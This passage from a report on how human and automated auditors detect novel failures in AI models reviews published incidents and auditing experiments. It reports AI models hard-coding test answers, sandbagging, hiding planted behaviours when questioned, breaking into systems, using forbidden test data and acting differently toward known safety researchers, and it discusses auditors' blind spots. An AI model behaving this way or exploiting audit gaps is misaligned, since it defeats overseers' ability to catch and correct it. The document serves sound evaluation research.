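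OpenAI soon changed ChatGPT so that the best-known glitch tokens stopped working. In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo took up the general problem in *Fishing for Magikarp*, which gives automatic methods for finding undertrained tokens and reports them in many other models. Developers can use these methods to check a model before release, whereas the work began with two people typing odd words into GPT-3.

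Both discoveries depended on someone pursuing an oddity unrelated to their original question. Neither team was under pressure to approve a product, which fits the conditions Hatano and Inagaki described. It is less clear how much rare ability the discoverers needed. Most people would notice if a model said that humans should be enslaved, but it was harder to have a reason to ask the model about philosophy after teaching it to write bad code.

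### What the published cases leave out

This record leaves out failures that nobody noticed. The January break-in went unnoticed until August, and the glitch tokens went unnoticed for almost four years. A company can look for other failures by reading more transcripts, but this has limits. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, which would miss any failure that didn't involve it.

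The public record also lacks flags that came to nothing. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Its testers' unease about the April 2025 update was an excellent warning if that was the only update that worried them, but nearly worthless if all five did. OpenAI has published nothing that shows which is true. Georgetown Law asked which reports from testers and red teams the company holds and what it did about them, and the answer would help fill this gap. Østergaard's editorial raises a similar difficulty, because specialists in many fields have warned about chatbots since 2022 and people remember the warnings that came true.

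Companies also decide what to publish. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts are unusually frank, but Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Other developers may have had worse failures and said nothing. Hindsight may also have made a vague remark such as "slightly off" seem more precise than it was, as it may have done with the fire officers' memories.

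### Five kinds of expertise in six cases

The table matches the cases to the five kinds of expertise that might help an evaluator. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be different. Understanding of training helped people explain several failures afterwards, but it was not how anyone first noticed them. This counts somewhat against the prediction drawn from Hatano and Inagaki that people who know why things work will notice first. It may also mean that the people with this knowledge were not the ones reading the model's answers. Investigative skill helped most in establishing that an oddity was a failure, though outsiders or outside events often started the process. The person who first noticed a failure could seldom explain it, as with the first AIDS cases in 1981.

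| Case | Long contact with models | Understanding of training | Knowledge of the field of harm | Investigative skill | Outsider's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers sensed a change but did not name it | Explained the cause afterwards | Played no visible part before launch | Nobody turned the hunch into a test before launch | Users exposed the problem in about three days |
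| Chatbots and delusions, 2023–25 | Played no visible part | Linked the harm to agreeable models later | A psychiatrist predicted the harm almost two years early | Case reports, records research and a benchmark came later | Relatives and a journalist brought cases to light |
| Claude's break-ins, 2026 | Earlier cases helped Anthropic classify the behaviour | Found no definite cause | Security specialists missed the open connection | Experiments overturned the first explanation | OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search |
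| False police tip, 2026 | Played no visible part | Anthropic is changing its training in response | Missing when somebody wrote the test's rules | A widening search found the tip after 72 days | Police knew nothing until Anthropic told them |
| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | Researchers knew the original model did not answer this way | Specialists found the result surprising | Not needed | Unrelated questions and controlled comparisons established the effect | Researchers outside the developer found it |
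| Glitch tokens, 2023 | Not needed | Explained the strange tokens afterwards | Not needed | Two researchers followed up an odd cluster | Researchers outside the developer found it |

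## Controlled tests of human and automated auditors on AI models

Researchers can plant flaws in AI models, or errors in AI-written work, to measure how often auditors miss them, which they can't learn from published cases. In several of these experiments the auditor is itself an AI model. This makes it easier to repeat an investigation thousands of times, but the results are only indirect evidence about what people can do.

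### An AI investigator and 56 flawed models

For *AuditBench*, published in February 2026, researchers gave 56 copies of a language model extra training so that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, with four copies for each behaviour. Some copies flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The researchers also trained every copy not to admit its behaviour when asked.

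The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and instructed to identify the planted behaviour. It questioned a model until it reached a fixed text limit, then listed ten guesses. Another AI model checked whether any of the ten was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of every model with each of 13 sets of tools, nearly 12,000 in all.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
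|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model supplying varied passages of plain text for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model supplying varied prompts that made the tested model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model supplying varied openings for the tested model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts of 50 conversations from an automated audit | 30.9% |
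| A way of pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second model to generate a wide range of inputs. When the agent had the same techniques but had to think up the inputs itself, it succeeded in about 35% of investigations, no better than with chat alone. The gain therefore seems to have come more from the variety of the inputs than from the techniques.

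The agent could identify some behaviours through chat alone. In 60 of 64 investigations, it identified the models that withhold information when users might harm animals. But it rarely identified the models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally, since it had no particular reason to pose as one of those researchers. When a tool made two of these models write the user's side of the conversation, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of the other.

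Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of investigations in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has developed a flaw by accident, so 58% is not an estimate of how many real flaws such an agent would catch. A more capable agent would probably do better.

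### When good evidence did not lead to the right answer

Some tools produced relevant evidence without helping the agent much, partly because the agent used them badly. It never tried plain-text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it. When it could choose the opening words of a model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. Similarly, the chess players in Bilalić and colleagues' experiments searched for a better move but kept looking at the squares that mattered to their first idea.

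Other tools distracted the agent. When it read summaries from the automated audit, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those investigations it asked about ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. It found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 investigations. This result is consistent with Klein and colleagues' prediction that people who receive a computer's assessment would detect problems later than people who make their own. But the summaries helped the agent find another behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which it found 41 times instead of 17.

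The agent also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. When it audited a model that cheats on programming tests, one tool showed internal activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests. Despite this strong clue, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. Another model becomes drastically peppier as a conversation goes on. The summaries described its rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

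The data-frame theory describes how people revise a working explanation, or frame. In its terms, the agent elaborated a frame that it should have replaced. The trainee nurse who saw a baby's temperature falling and turned up the heat made the same kind of mistake, but the causes may differ. The nurse may have become committed to her first explanation, while the agent may simply favour a label that comes up often in writing about AI.

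Still, the peppy model shows why auditors need to know more than the name of a failure. An auditor who also knew how sycophancy differs from cheerfulness could have made a false statement and checked whether the model agreed with it. Similarly, the doctors in Mamede and colleagues' study resisted a misleading diagnosis when they knew which findings distinguished it from the alternatives.

In an auditing game for human teams that *AuditBench* describes, three of four teams found a hidden objective related to reward hacking. Their success rate is not directly comparable with the agent's lower one, because the teams investigated a different model under different conditions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team examined ten models for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Because only one team played, the researchers could not estimate a detection rate, and they could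 not repeat the game with people who had learned the answers. Several techniques looked promising only after the investigators knew which models were sandbagging. The researchers judged in December 2025 that people were still better at detection than automated auditors.

### Students with AI helpers

Park, Barreto and colleagues, in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (September 2026), tested whether AI help makes inexperienced people better auditors. They had 71 students, most of whom had never done red teaming, try to make an AI shopping assistant fail. Each worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI helpers, and about half started with the helpers. One helper suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures in the assistant's replies, and the third drafted a report.

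On average, students judged 4.0% of their attempts successful without help and 14.2% with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way. They made only about four attempts per session, so many would probably have found nothing even if they had some talent for the work.

The average student tried 3.3 kinds of attack with the helpers and 2.5 without. As a group, though, the students tried every kind of attack on the researchers' list and covered all eight listed types of failure, such as inventing product details or ignoring a customer's budget, both with and without help. The flagging helper used the same list of eight. The study therefore tested how well people search for known types of failure, and a student who noticed a ninth type would have had to file it under one of the eight.

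Suggestions could also narrow a student's thinking. Twenty-four students said the suggestions had led them to attacks they might not have imagined, but six said the suggestions had steered them. One noticed that the messages they wrote themselves had begun to follow "a similar style". In a team, this could reduce the benefit of hiring people with different backgrounds.

Students often left the helpers' work unchanged, submitting 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. The flagging helper marked 275 of 310 replies as failures, and students kept its category for 264 of these (96%). Yet they counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successes. If a failure means the same thing as a successful attack, at least four in five flags were false alarms by the students' own count, and students kept labels for failures they didn't think had occurred.

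The rise in success is hard to interpret because the students decided what counted as a success. When they had AI help, they saw the helper's verdict before deciding, and they rated 43% of replies as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% when working alone. They may have found worse replies or judged similar replies more harshly. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations again without knowing which ones involved AI help.

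### Finding errors in AI-written research

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment with clearer scoring, described in *DiscoveryAgent*. The paper is named after an AI system that carries out long scientific projects and records every step. The researchers took a paper the system had written about its work on predicting the effects of changes in proteins, and inserted errors that misrepresented what the code or the records showed. Four reviewers had an hour with the paper and the code. Four others also had the records and an AI auditor that could search them and answer questions.

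Reviewers with the AI auditor found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each, compared with 0.25 for reviewers without it. The group with the auditor reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched an inserted error, while the other group reported 21, only one of which matched. The auditor therefore increased the share of reports that matched inserted errors as well as the number of reports. The unmatched reports could still include real errors that nobody had planted.

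The difference is striking, but there were only eight reviewers, and one group had both the project's records and an AI auditor while the other had neither. The group without the records may have had no way to catch an inserted error that contradicted them but not the code.

Queen and colleagues also tested AI auditors working alone, on a report about classifying stars. They took 50 claims from the report and altered 25 of them, for instance by inflating a result or removing a caveat. They scored each auditor by

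$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $R$ is the hit rate, the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged, and $P$ is the share of its flags that were correct. A perfect auditor scores 1. The best AI model scored 0.965 when it could search DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 when it had only the report. The model was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the evidence it could reach. Similarly, an evaluator who sees only a model's final answers could fail for lack of evidence, whatever her expertise.

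The form of the records also mattered. In a test using another AI system's records, all three auditors missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The records contained this information, but it was spread over several experiments.

Recognizing some errors requires knowledge of the subject. An audit of a project on immune cells found that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, treating all genes beginning with "CD" as related. This makes no biological sense, but a programmer could read the code and conclude that it worked. A human reviewer also corrected the AI auditor when it reported a numerical error. The reviewer pointed to evidence in a figure, and the auditor withdrew the claim.

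The AI auditor also helped find a failure that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had been using predictions that came from the hidden test data, which it had downloaded despite instructions not to. Finding this failure is better evidence of practical value than finding the planted errors, but cheating with test data is a familiar failure that any experienced machine-learning researcher would think to check for.

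### Knowing that there is something to find

Auditors in these experiments had at least some idea of what they were looking for. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much such information matters to an automated auditor. The study used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents a scenario and plays the user and the surroundings while the tested model responds. Three other AI models then score from 1 to 10 how strongly the response shows a given behaviour.

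The auditor always had a description of the behaviour. In some runs it also had a real codebase. In others it also had records of the tested model on a related benchmark and the benchmark's abstract, which briefly summarizes what it measures. The table shows the average scores for reward hacking, each based on about 20 runs.

| Auditor and tested model | Description only | With codebase | With records and abstract |
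|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 testing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Slater and colleagues got most of the same increase when they gave the auditors only the abstract, without the records, which suggests that most of the increase did not depend on learning each model's habits. The auditors already knew the definition of reward hacking, so the abstract probably helped by giving them a more concrete idea of the situations in which it occurs, but nobody can write such an abstract for an unprecedented failure.

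The finding is fragile because the increase disappeared when the researchers used another team's description of reward hacking, and the extra material had no consistent effect on two other behaviours. The codebase lowered the scores, perhaps because it limited what the auditor came up with or because the more realistic setting made the tested models behave better. If the second explanation is right, some of the high scores came from behaviour that would be less common in real work. Given only the description, one auditor got a score of 1.7 from Grok 4.5 and the other got 4.8, so an evaluator's view of the model could have depended heavily on which auditor they used.

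Telling an auditor that a flaw exists makes the task easier, even without saying what the flaw is. The agent in *AuditBench* knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so it had good reason to continue after a run of ordinary replies and to take small oddities seriously. An evaluator testing a new model has to decide whether an oddity is worth a day's work, when most reveal no flaw. The difference can be large in practice. In the case of Anthropic's break-ins, staff found in a day what they had missed for months, once OpenAI's disclosure had given them a reason to look.

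The agent could also make ten guesses and succeed if one was right, with no penalty for the other nine. And because every model in the set had a flaw, the experiment could not measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that had none. Queen and colleagues did include sound claims, but they altered half of all the claims. An auditor that caught 96% of altered claims and wrongly flagged 4% of sound ones would score about as well as their best one did. If only ten of 1,000 claims were wrong, the same auditor would catch nine or ten errors and raise about 40 false alarms.

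Planted behaviours are known in advance, and they have other weaknesses as stand-ins for unprecedented failures. Training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave traces that make the behaviour easier to detect than a flaw that arose gradually. The scoring also rewards only finding the planted behaviour, so an agent that discovered a worse and previously unknown flaw in the underlying model would get no credit.

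A closer test would be to give evaluators an ordinary assignment on a mixture of sound and flawed models, without mentioning flaws, and count the problems they report. Researchers could surprise each person only once, as with the gorilla in the lung scan, so they would need many evaluators. AI auditors can start afresh each time, but researchers would still have to decide how much to reveal in the instructions.

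### Predicting where a model will fail

Evaluators can't test everything, so they have to use what they have already seen to guess where a model is likely to fail. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such guesses. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

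For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate at all. When they did, they followed fairly predictable patterns, of the kind they might use in judging another person's knowledge. Someone who can do college physics can surely do school arithmetic. Language models do not always follow these patterns, and this affects how useful they are. If people choose what to ask, a model's performance in use is

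$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of the questions given to model $f$ that are question $x$, and $t$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user realises this and asks for nothing else. It gets everything right. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Its user sees the advanced work, assumes the basics are safe and asks for all three equally often, so a third of the answers are wrong. The second model is more capable, yet it makes more mistakes in use.

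Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes had serious consequences, people were overconfident about the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4. The participants were not evaluators and based each judgement on a single answer, so longer experience might correct the error. But an evaluator who has just watched a model solve a very hard problem should be careful about assuming that it will solve easier ones.

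Later research suggests that people can learn a model's weaknesses once someone has identified them. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) found that people who learned which kinds of question a model often got wrong became better at anticipating its errors. But their answers when working with the model were no more accurate, perhaps because knowing when to distrust it doesn't help someone who can't solve the problem either.

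There may be less to teach about better models. Stringham and colleagues searched 4,900 school mathematics problems for types that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for the older GPT-3.5, accounting for 37.6% of its errors, but only one for GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2%. Automated methods had mixed success in finding these patterns, which the researchers already knew existed.

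Experts in a subject can also help predict where a model will make errors, even if they don't know how it works. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on the experiments that human experts had rated easier and more feasible to predict, while the models' own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Such expert advice helps with ordinary wrong answers, but there is little reason to think it would have pointed to a glitch token or a false police tip.

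People without that knowledge may judge answers by their appearance. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on the answers' length, formality and number of citations. Long experience of reading model output won't help much if an evaluator has learned to trust these cues.

### Models that respond to the tester

An evaluator's sense of what is normal also depends on how a model treats her. In *user awareness in frontier models*, published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce made up accounts for 280 people in four equal groups: famous people in AI, invented employees of the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. They gave Claude the same tasks under each identity, such as grading an answer or handling a request that might be harmful. The user's name, email address and job appeared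 in the background information, as they might in real use.

With famous people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These average differences are tiny, but Claude responded noticeably differently to some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, that confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat borderline requests from the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious.

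Well-known safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall shifts. The model may therefore behave slightly unusually with some of the people who have the most experience of looking for failures. Invented employees of the same organisations had smaller shifts in the same direction, so the problem isn't limited to famous evaluators.

Evaluators can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal whether the user's identity changed its behaviour. That identity appeared in 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning records but in less than 3% of those from the latest Claude and GPT models, even though these models' behaviour still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception among recent models, at 63%. A simpler precaution is to repeat a test under several ordinary identities. Zhong and colleagues point out that tests using only invented people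 and companies would miss behaviour that depends on a real person's identity.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara varied the user's English proficiency, education and country in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, and concluded that the models' failings fell disproportionately on vulnerable people. A team of highly educated evaluators who are fluent in English could use a model for months and seldom see those failings.

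AISI studied how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, and tested 17 text models and six speech models. Only 31% of people asked directly when the situation was ambiguous. They were much less likely to ask outright in conversations about dating, which AISI suggests was to avoid offending a real match. People's questions varied far more than machine-written ones, and the wording and context affected whether a model disclosed that it was an AI more than the choice of model did. An automated auditor that writes its own questions could therefore miss a failure that appears only when someone asks tactfully.

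These findings have led to a dispute about whether evaluators should spend more time reading real conversations. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors cannot trust test environments alone and need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

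Steinhardt is right about the timing, because a failure may already have hurt someone by the time it appears in real conversations. But nobody anticipated some of the failures in the published cases, and the first chance to notice them came in real use. Chiodo's approach would probably catch a common failure quickly, as the public did with the flattering GPT-4o update.

Reading random conversations would help much less with rare failures. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, an evaluator who reads 1,000 random conversations has only about a 10% chance of coming across it, and then still has to recognise it. Evaluators can create rare situations on purpose in tests, but they need to check the results against real use. Anthropic made a similar point in July 2026, saying that the effect of one alarming test transcript on anyone's view of the risk should depend on whether a similar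 situation could plausibly arise in practice and whether the model would behave the same way there.

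## Staffing and training an evaluation team

Regulators and AI companies have begun to set rules for who evaluates AI models and under what conditions. Nobody has tested whether the people these rules favour are better at noticing failures, let alone unprecedented ones. Still, research on experts in other fields supports some of the rules better than others, and it suggests hiring and training methods that the rules omit.

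### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires an evaluation team to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk it is testing for. A doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience in research or engineering would indicate this. So would three years of work in a directly relevant field, or having developed an evaluation method that passed peer review or became widely used. In a new field, experience from another field counts if the knowledge carries over directly.

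Under the chapter, evaluators should also get, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, information about its training data and the results of earlier tests. They need engineering help and enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days.

Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to an earlier one they have already found acceptably safe, or they search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The definition of "qualified" matters here because a company that interprets it narrowly can more easily conclude that no suitable outsider exists.

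Some in the industry opposed detailed credential requirements while the Code was in draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that requirements such as a doctorate favour one type of assessor without evidence that this type does better work. In large companies, researchers may design an evaluation that security engineers then run, so the paper argues that one profile won't fit everybody. It recommends keeping credentials optional until somebody develops verifiable standards. The final Code partly addresses this by calling its qualifications indicative and accepting equivalents. But the paper also calls for outside evaluation itself to be optional, so its objection was not only about allowing more varied assessors.

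The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026 from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, calls on developers to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. It sets five minimum conditions: real independence, a range of expertise from several evaluation organisations, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a company's senior risk staff. The letter calls for "deep relevant technical expertise" but does not specify degrees or years of experience.

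Maurice Chiodo's rule is that auditors must mirror the development team. He told Krywko that nobody can audit a development role that has no counterpart among the auditors. He also thinks auditors need access to staff more than to files, because getting a million documents helps them no more than getting none.

American companies have deadlines for setting up safety oversight but few requirements for the people who carry it out. According to Stan, each of the six companies that signed the White House's AI accord should have an internal team monitoring safety, an external auditor and a public timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and none specifies what an auditor should know or when the audit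 must be finished. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House wants controls that stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". That phrase describes the break-ins of summer 2026 well, but an auditor hired to check for such access would have no particular reason to notice a different kind of failure.

### Which requirements the evidence supports

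The best-supported requirement is that a team have both technical expertise and knowledge of the field where harm occurs. In Itkonen and colleagues' study, software testers found different faults with each kind of knowledge. The Code allows a team to split these between members, but the spreadsheet experiment suggests that at least some members should have both.

Evaluation teams have much less reason to insist on a doctorate. Barnett and Koslowski ruled out education as the source of the consultants' advantage over restaurant managers, and the early chatbot red teamers' education ranged from high school to doctorates. A research degree gives practice in designing experiments, which helps with reproducing a failure, but Schraagen's psychologists had that practice and still designed worse studies outside their own speciality.

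Someone who has published an evaluation method has shown that they can measure a risk once it has been described, but they may not be able to notice a risk that nobody has described. Three years of experience is weak evidence of skill unless the experience was varied, and the restaurant managers' experience wasn't.

These qualifications also refer to a particular risk, and the Code specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, but a company could find excellent people for each of the four and have nobody whose job is to notice a fifth. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter saw a similar gap at the EU's AI Office. In a statement published with the final version, they complained that its staff face constant urgent deadlines and that scanning the frontier of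 AI development is "nobody's job". They recommended a separate foresight unit. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, addresses part of the problem by including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

There is better evidence for the Code's working conditions than for its credentials. Queen and colleagues' AI auditor performed far better with access to a project's full records, and no plausible difference between two applicants' degrees would matter that much. No study shows that 20 days is better than 10 or 40, but evaluators who are short of time will probably finish the required tests and skip the exploration.

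Chiodo's rule would bring in people who understand how developers train models and could explain many failures quickly. It would also give the audit team the same professions as the developers, and probably many of the same assumptions. If a developer employs no psychiatrist, a team that mirrors it exactly won't have one either. The rule makes sense as a minimum, with other specialists added.

The industry paper is therefore right that nobody has shown that credentials identify better evaluators. But companies can still set a standard by testing candidates on the work itself.

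### Why five similar testers are not enough

The evidence behind advice on building a team varies widely in strength. Some advice is *directly supported*, meaning researchers have observed the effect in people or automated auditors working on AI systems. Some is *inferred* from other fields or from a few real cases. The rest is *untested*, meaning it is reasonable but nobody has tried it.

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows why the mix of people matters. Suppose a team has five testers, each of whom notices 20% of failures. If what one notices has no connection with what the others notice, the team as a whole notices

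$$1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$$

Now suppose all five trained in the same field and are blind to the same half of failures. Each still notices 20% overall, because each notices 40% of the other half. Together they notice

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.6^5) = 46\%$$

The testers' individual records would not show the difference. Hiring a sixth tester like them would raise the share of failures the team notices to only 48%, and no number of such testers could raise it above 50%, because they would all miss the same half. Replacing one of the original five with someone who notices 20% of all failures, including those in that half, would raise it to 55%. A replacement who noticed only 10% would still bring it to 49%, so the best person to add may be someone who does worse than the rest when tested alone.

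The example leaves out false alarms, which an unusual recruit may raise more often. It also depends on the whole team learning what any one person notices, although groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. A manager can't measure which failures each evaluator would miss when nobody has described those failures yet, and differences in training and work history are only a rough sign of different blind spots.

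With those limits in mind, a team of six might look like this.

| Places | Whom to hire | What they add | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | People with long experience of models from several developers | A sense of what is normal, so that departures stand out | Inferred from nurses, software testers and consultants |
| 1 | Someone who has trained models | Guesses about which shortcuts the training rewarded | Inferred; in published cases this explained failures that others had noticed |
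| 1 | An experimenter, from any science, who has learned how models work | Reproduces an odd result and tests rival explanations | Inferred from Anthropic's second look at its break-ins |
| 1 | A security or software tester | Watches the machines, tools and networks around the model | Inferred from the AISI incident |
| 1 | A series of visiting specialists, such as psychiatrists, teachers and fraud investigators | Recognise harm that looks harmless to programmers | Inferred from software testing and the warning about delusions |

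Before seeing a list of risks, the visiting specialists should use the model as their patients, pupils or clients might. In Itkonen and colleagues' study, most of the faults that domain experts found appeared almost immediately, so a week may be enough for a first visit (inferred).

One of the six should also collect small oddities from every testing team. This recommendation rests on a single case, Sandra Ford's, but the work takes only a few hours a week.

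People with no relevant expertise are a poor choice for permanent positions on the team. Experts from distant fields are more useful as consultants, once the team has noticed something it cannot explain. Both of these claims are inferences.

### Testing candidates on real work

In a hiring exercise, the team should give each candidate an ordinary task, without saying that there is a flaw to find, and see what else the candidate notices.

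For example, a company could give a candidate 20 transcripts of an agent fixing software and ask for a one-page summary of where the agent is useful. Sixteen would be sound, though some would contain harmless quirks. Four would contain a real problem, such as a file that later runs should not have been able to read. The examiner would count how many of the four the candidate mentions and how many of the sixteen they wrongly present as problems.

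In a second stage, the examiner would point out one oddity and invite questions. The candidate could ask for more transcripts, propose a test and receive the result. Schwartz and colleagues' study of plans for saving eagles suggests that the questions will reveal more than a first answer would. Finally, the candidate would write a short message to persuade a busy developer to look into the oddity. The three stages cover noticing, investigating and getting others to act, and the best candidate at one may be mediocre at another.

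Each stage of the test has some support from other fields, but nobody has tested whether people who do well on the whole test go on to catch more failures at work. Applicants for an evaluator's job will also suspect that something is wrong with the transcripts, even if the task sounds routine, so they will be more alert than they would be during normal work.

Four flaws are also too few to separate candidates of similar ability. If the pass mark is three, a candidate who notices half of all flaws has a 31% chance of passing, and one who notices three quarters has a 26% chance of failing. Using more flaws would reduce these errors, but it would also require many more transcripts, or the candidate would soon realise that flaws are common. The test is more useful for rejecting candidates who notice nothing or flag everything than for ranking those who do fairly well.

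### Practice cases and a library of old ones

New evaluators should first learn in detail how models ordinarily behave, by reading complete transcripts from several models and saying what they expect next before reading on (inferred from the studies of nurses and doctors). They can also practise predicting what a model will learn from a given reward (inferred from the trials of productive failure).

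After that, most practice should come unannounced during normal work. Someone outside the team would slip altered transcripts or specially trained models into the evaluators' workload, varying the type of flaw, the model and the setting. At the end of each week, evaluators would learn which cases were planted, including those they missed.

Evaluators usually learn about their false alarms but seldom about their misses. Planting transcripts with known flaws would show them what they missed and let a manager estimate their hit rates. If an evaluator reads 200 transcripts a week and five of them are planted, she will have read 100 planted transcripts after 20 weeks. If she caught the flaws in 60, her hit rate for flaws of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. That estimate is a less reliable guide to her chances of catching an unprecedented failure.

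The case for unannounced practice is inferred from the Delft trial with pilots, and the method has not been tested with evaluators. One risk is that an evaluator may mistake a real anomaly for an exercise and not investigate it. Teams could guard against this by treating every flag as real until the person who plants the cases confirms otherwise. That person would also need an exact list of the planted flaws to keep them out of reports about the actual model.

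A case library would preserve what evaluators learn from real work. For every flag, the tester would record what looked odd, what she had expected, which innocent explanations she considered and how confident she was. She would write this before anyone knew the outcome, to guard against hindsight, and somebody would add the outcome later. If the tester can say only that the model feels "off", a colleague could interview her with Klein and MacGregor's questions.

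The library should include false alarms, cases that looked suspicious but were sound, and failures that the team missed until a user or another company found them. When such a failure is found, the team can check who had read the old transcripts. The experiment with trainee firefighters gives some reason to expect evaluators to learn from their colleagues' misses (inferred). Over time the records would also show each tester's false-alarm rate, the figure missing from public accounts of OpenAI's GPT-4o testers.

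Evaluators who find no match in a library of past failures may be falsely reassured. Trainers could reduce this risk by presenting old cases as they looked at the time, without the names they were later given. For instance, a trainer could give an evaluator the first transcripts of emergent misalignment and ask what to do next. Afterwards, the trainer would ask what made the failure possible and where else the same cause might operate.

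Companies could test whether training helps evaluators recognize unfamiliar failures. A company with 40 evaluators could train 20 of them, chosen at random, and then give all 40 the same unfamiliar cases before training the rest. People who had not seen the training would design the cases, and the company would compare the two groups on false alarms as well as on failures correctly identified.

### What to leave to automated auditors

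Automated auditors should screen every transcript for known failures, since people can read only a small share of them. They are also good for trying many different inputs, and *AuditBench* directly supports this use. Using two or more auditors from different developers is also sensible, because the choice of auditor greatly affected how badly the same model seemed to behave in Slater and colleagues' experiment.

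People should read some complete transcripts before they see any automated summary. Summaries distracted the agent in *AuditBench*, and the students with AI helpers rarely changed a suggested label. Applying this recommendation to experienced evaluators is still an inference, since they might resist suggestions better than the students did. The transcripts should include a random sample, which may contain failures the screening wasn't designed to find, and a set of unusual runs, such as the longest or those in which the agent used a tool for the first time.

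Once a person has noticed something odd, automated auditors can search millions of records for similar cases and rerun a scenario with one detail changed. A person has to check what the search covered as well as what it found, because Anthropic's first search for break-ins had a gap.

The best way to divide work between people and software is untested, and it will change as the software improves. A team can keep its division up to date by giving both the same planted cases. If automated auditors begin to catch nearly everything that people catch, evaluators can spend more time on what the software still misses. But people would need to keep doing some independent reading, because the team can only find out what the software misses by comparing its results with theirs.

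### When a flag should delay a launch

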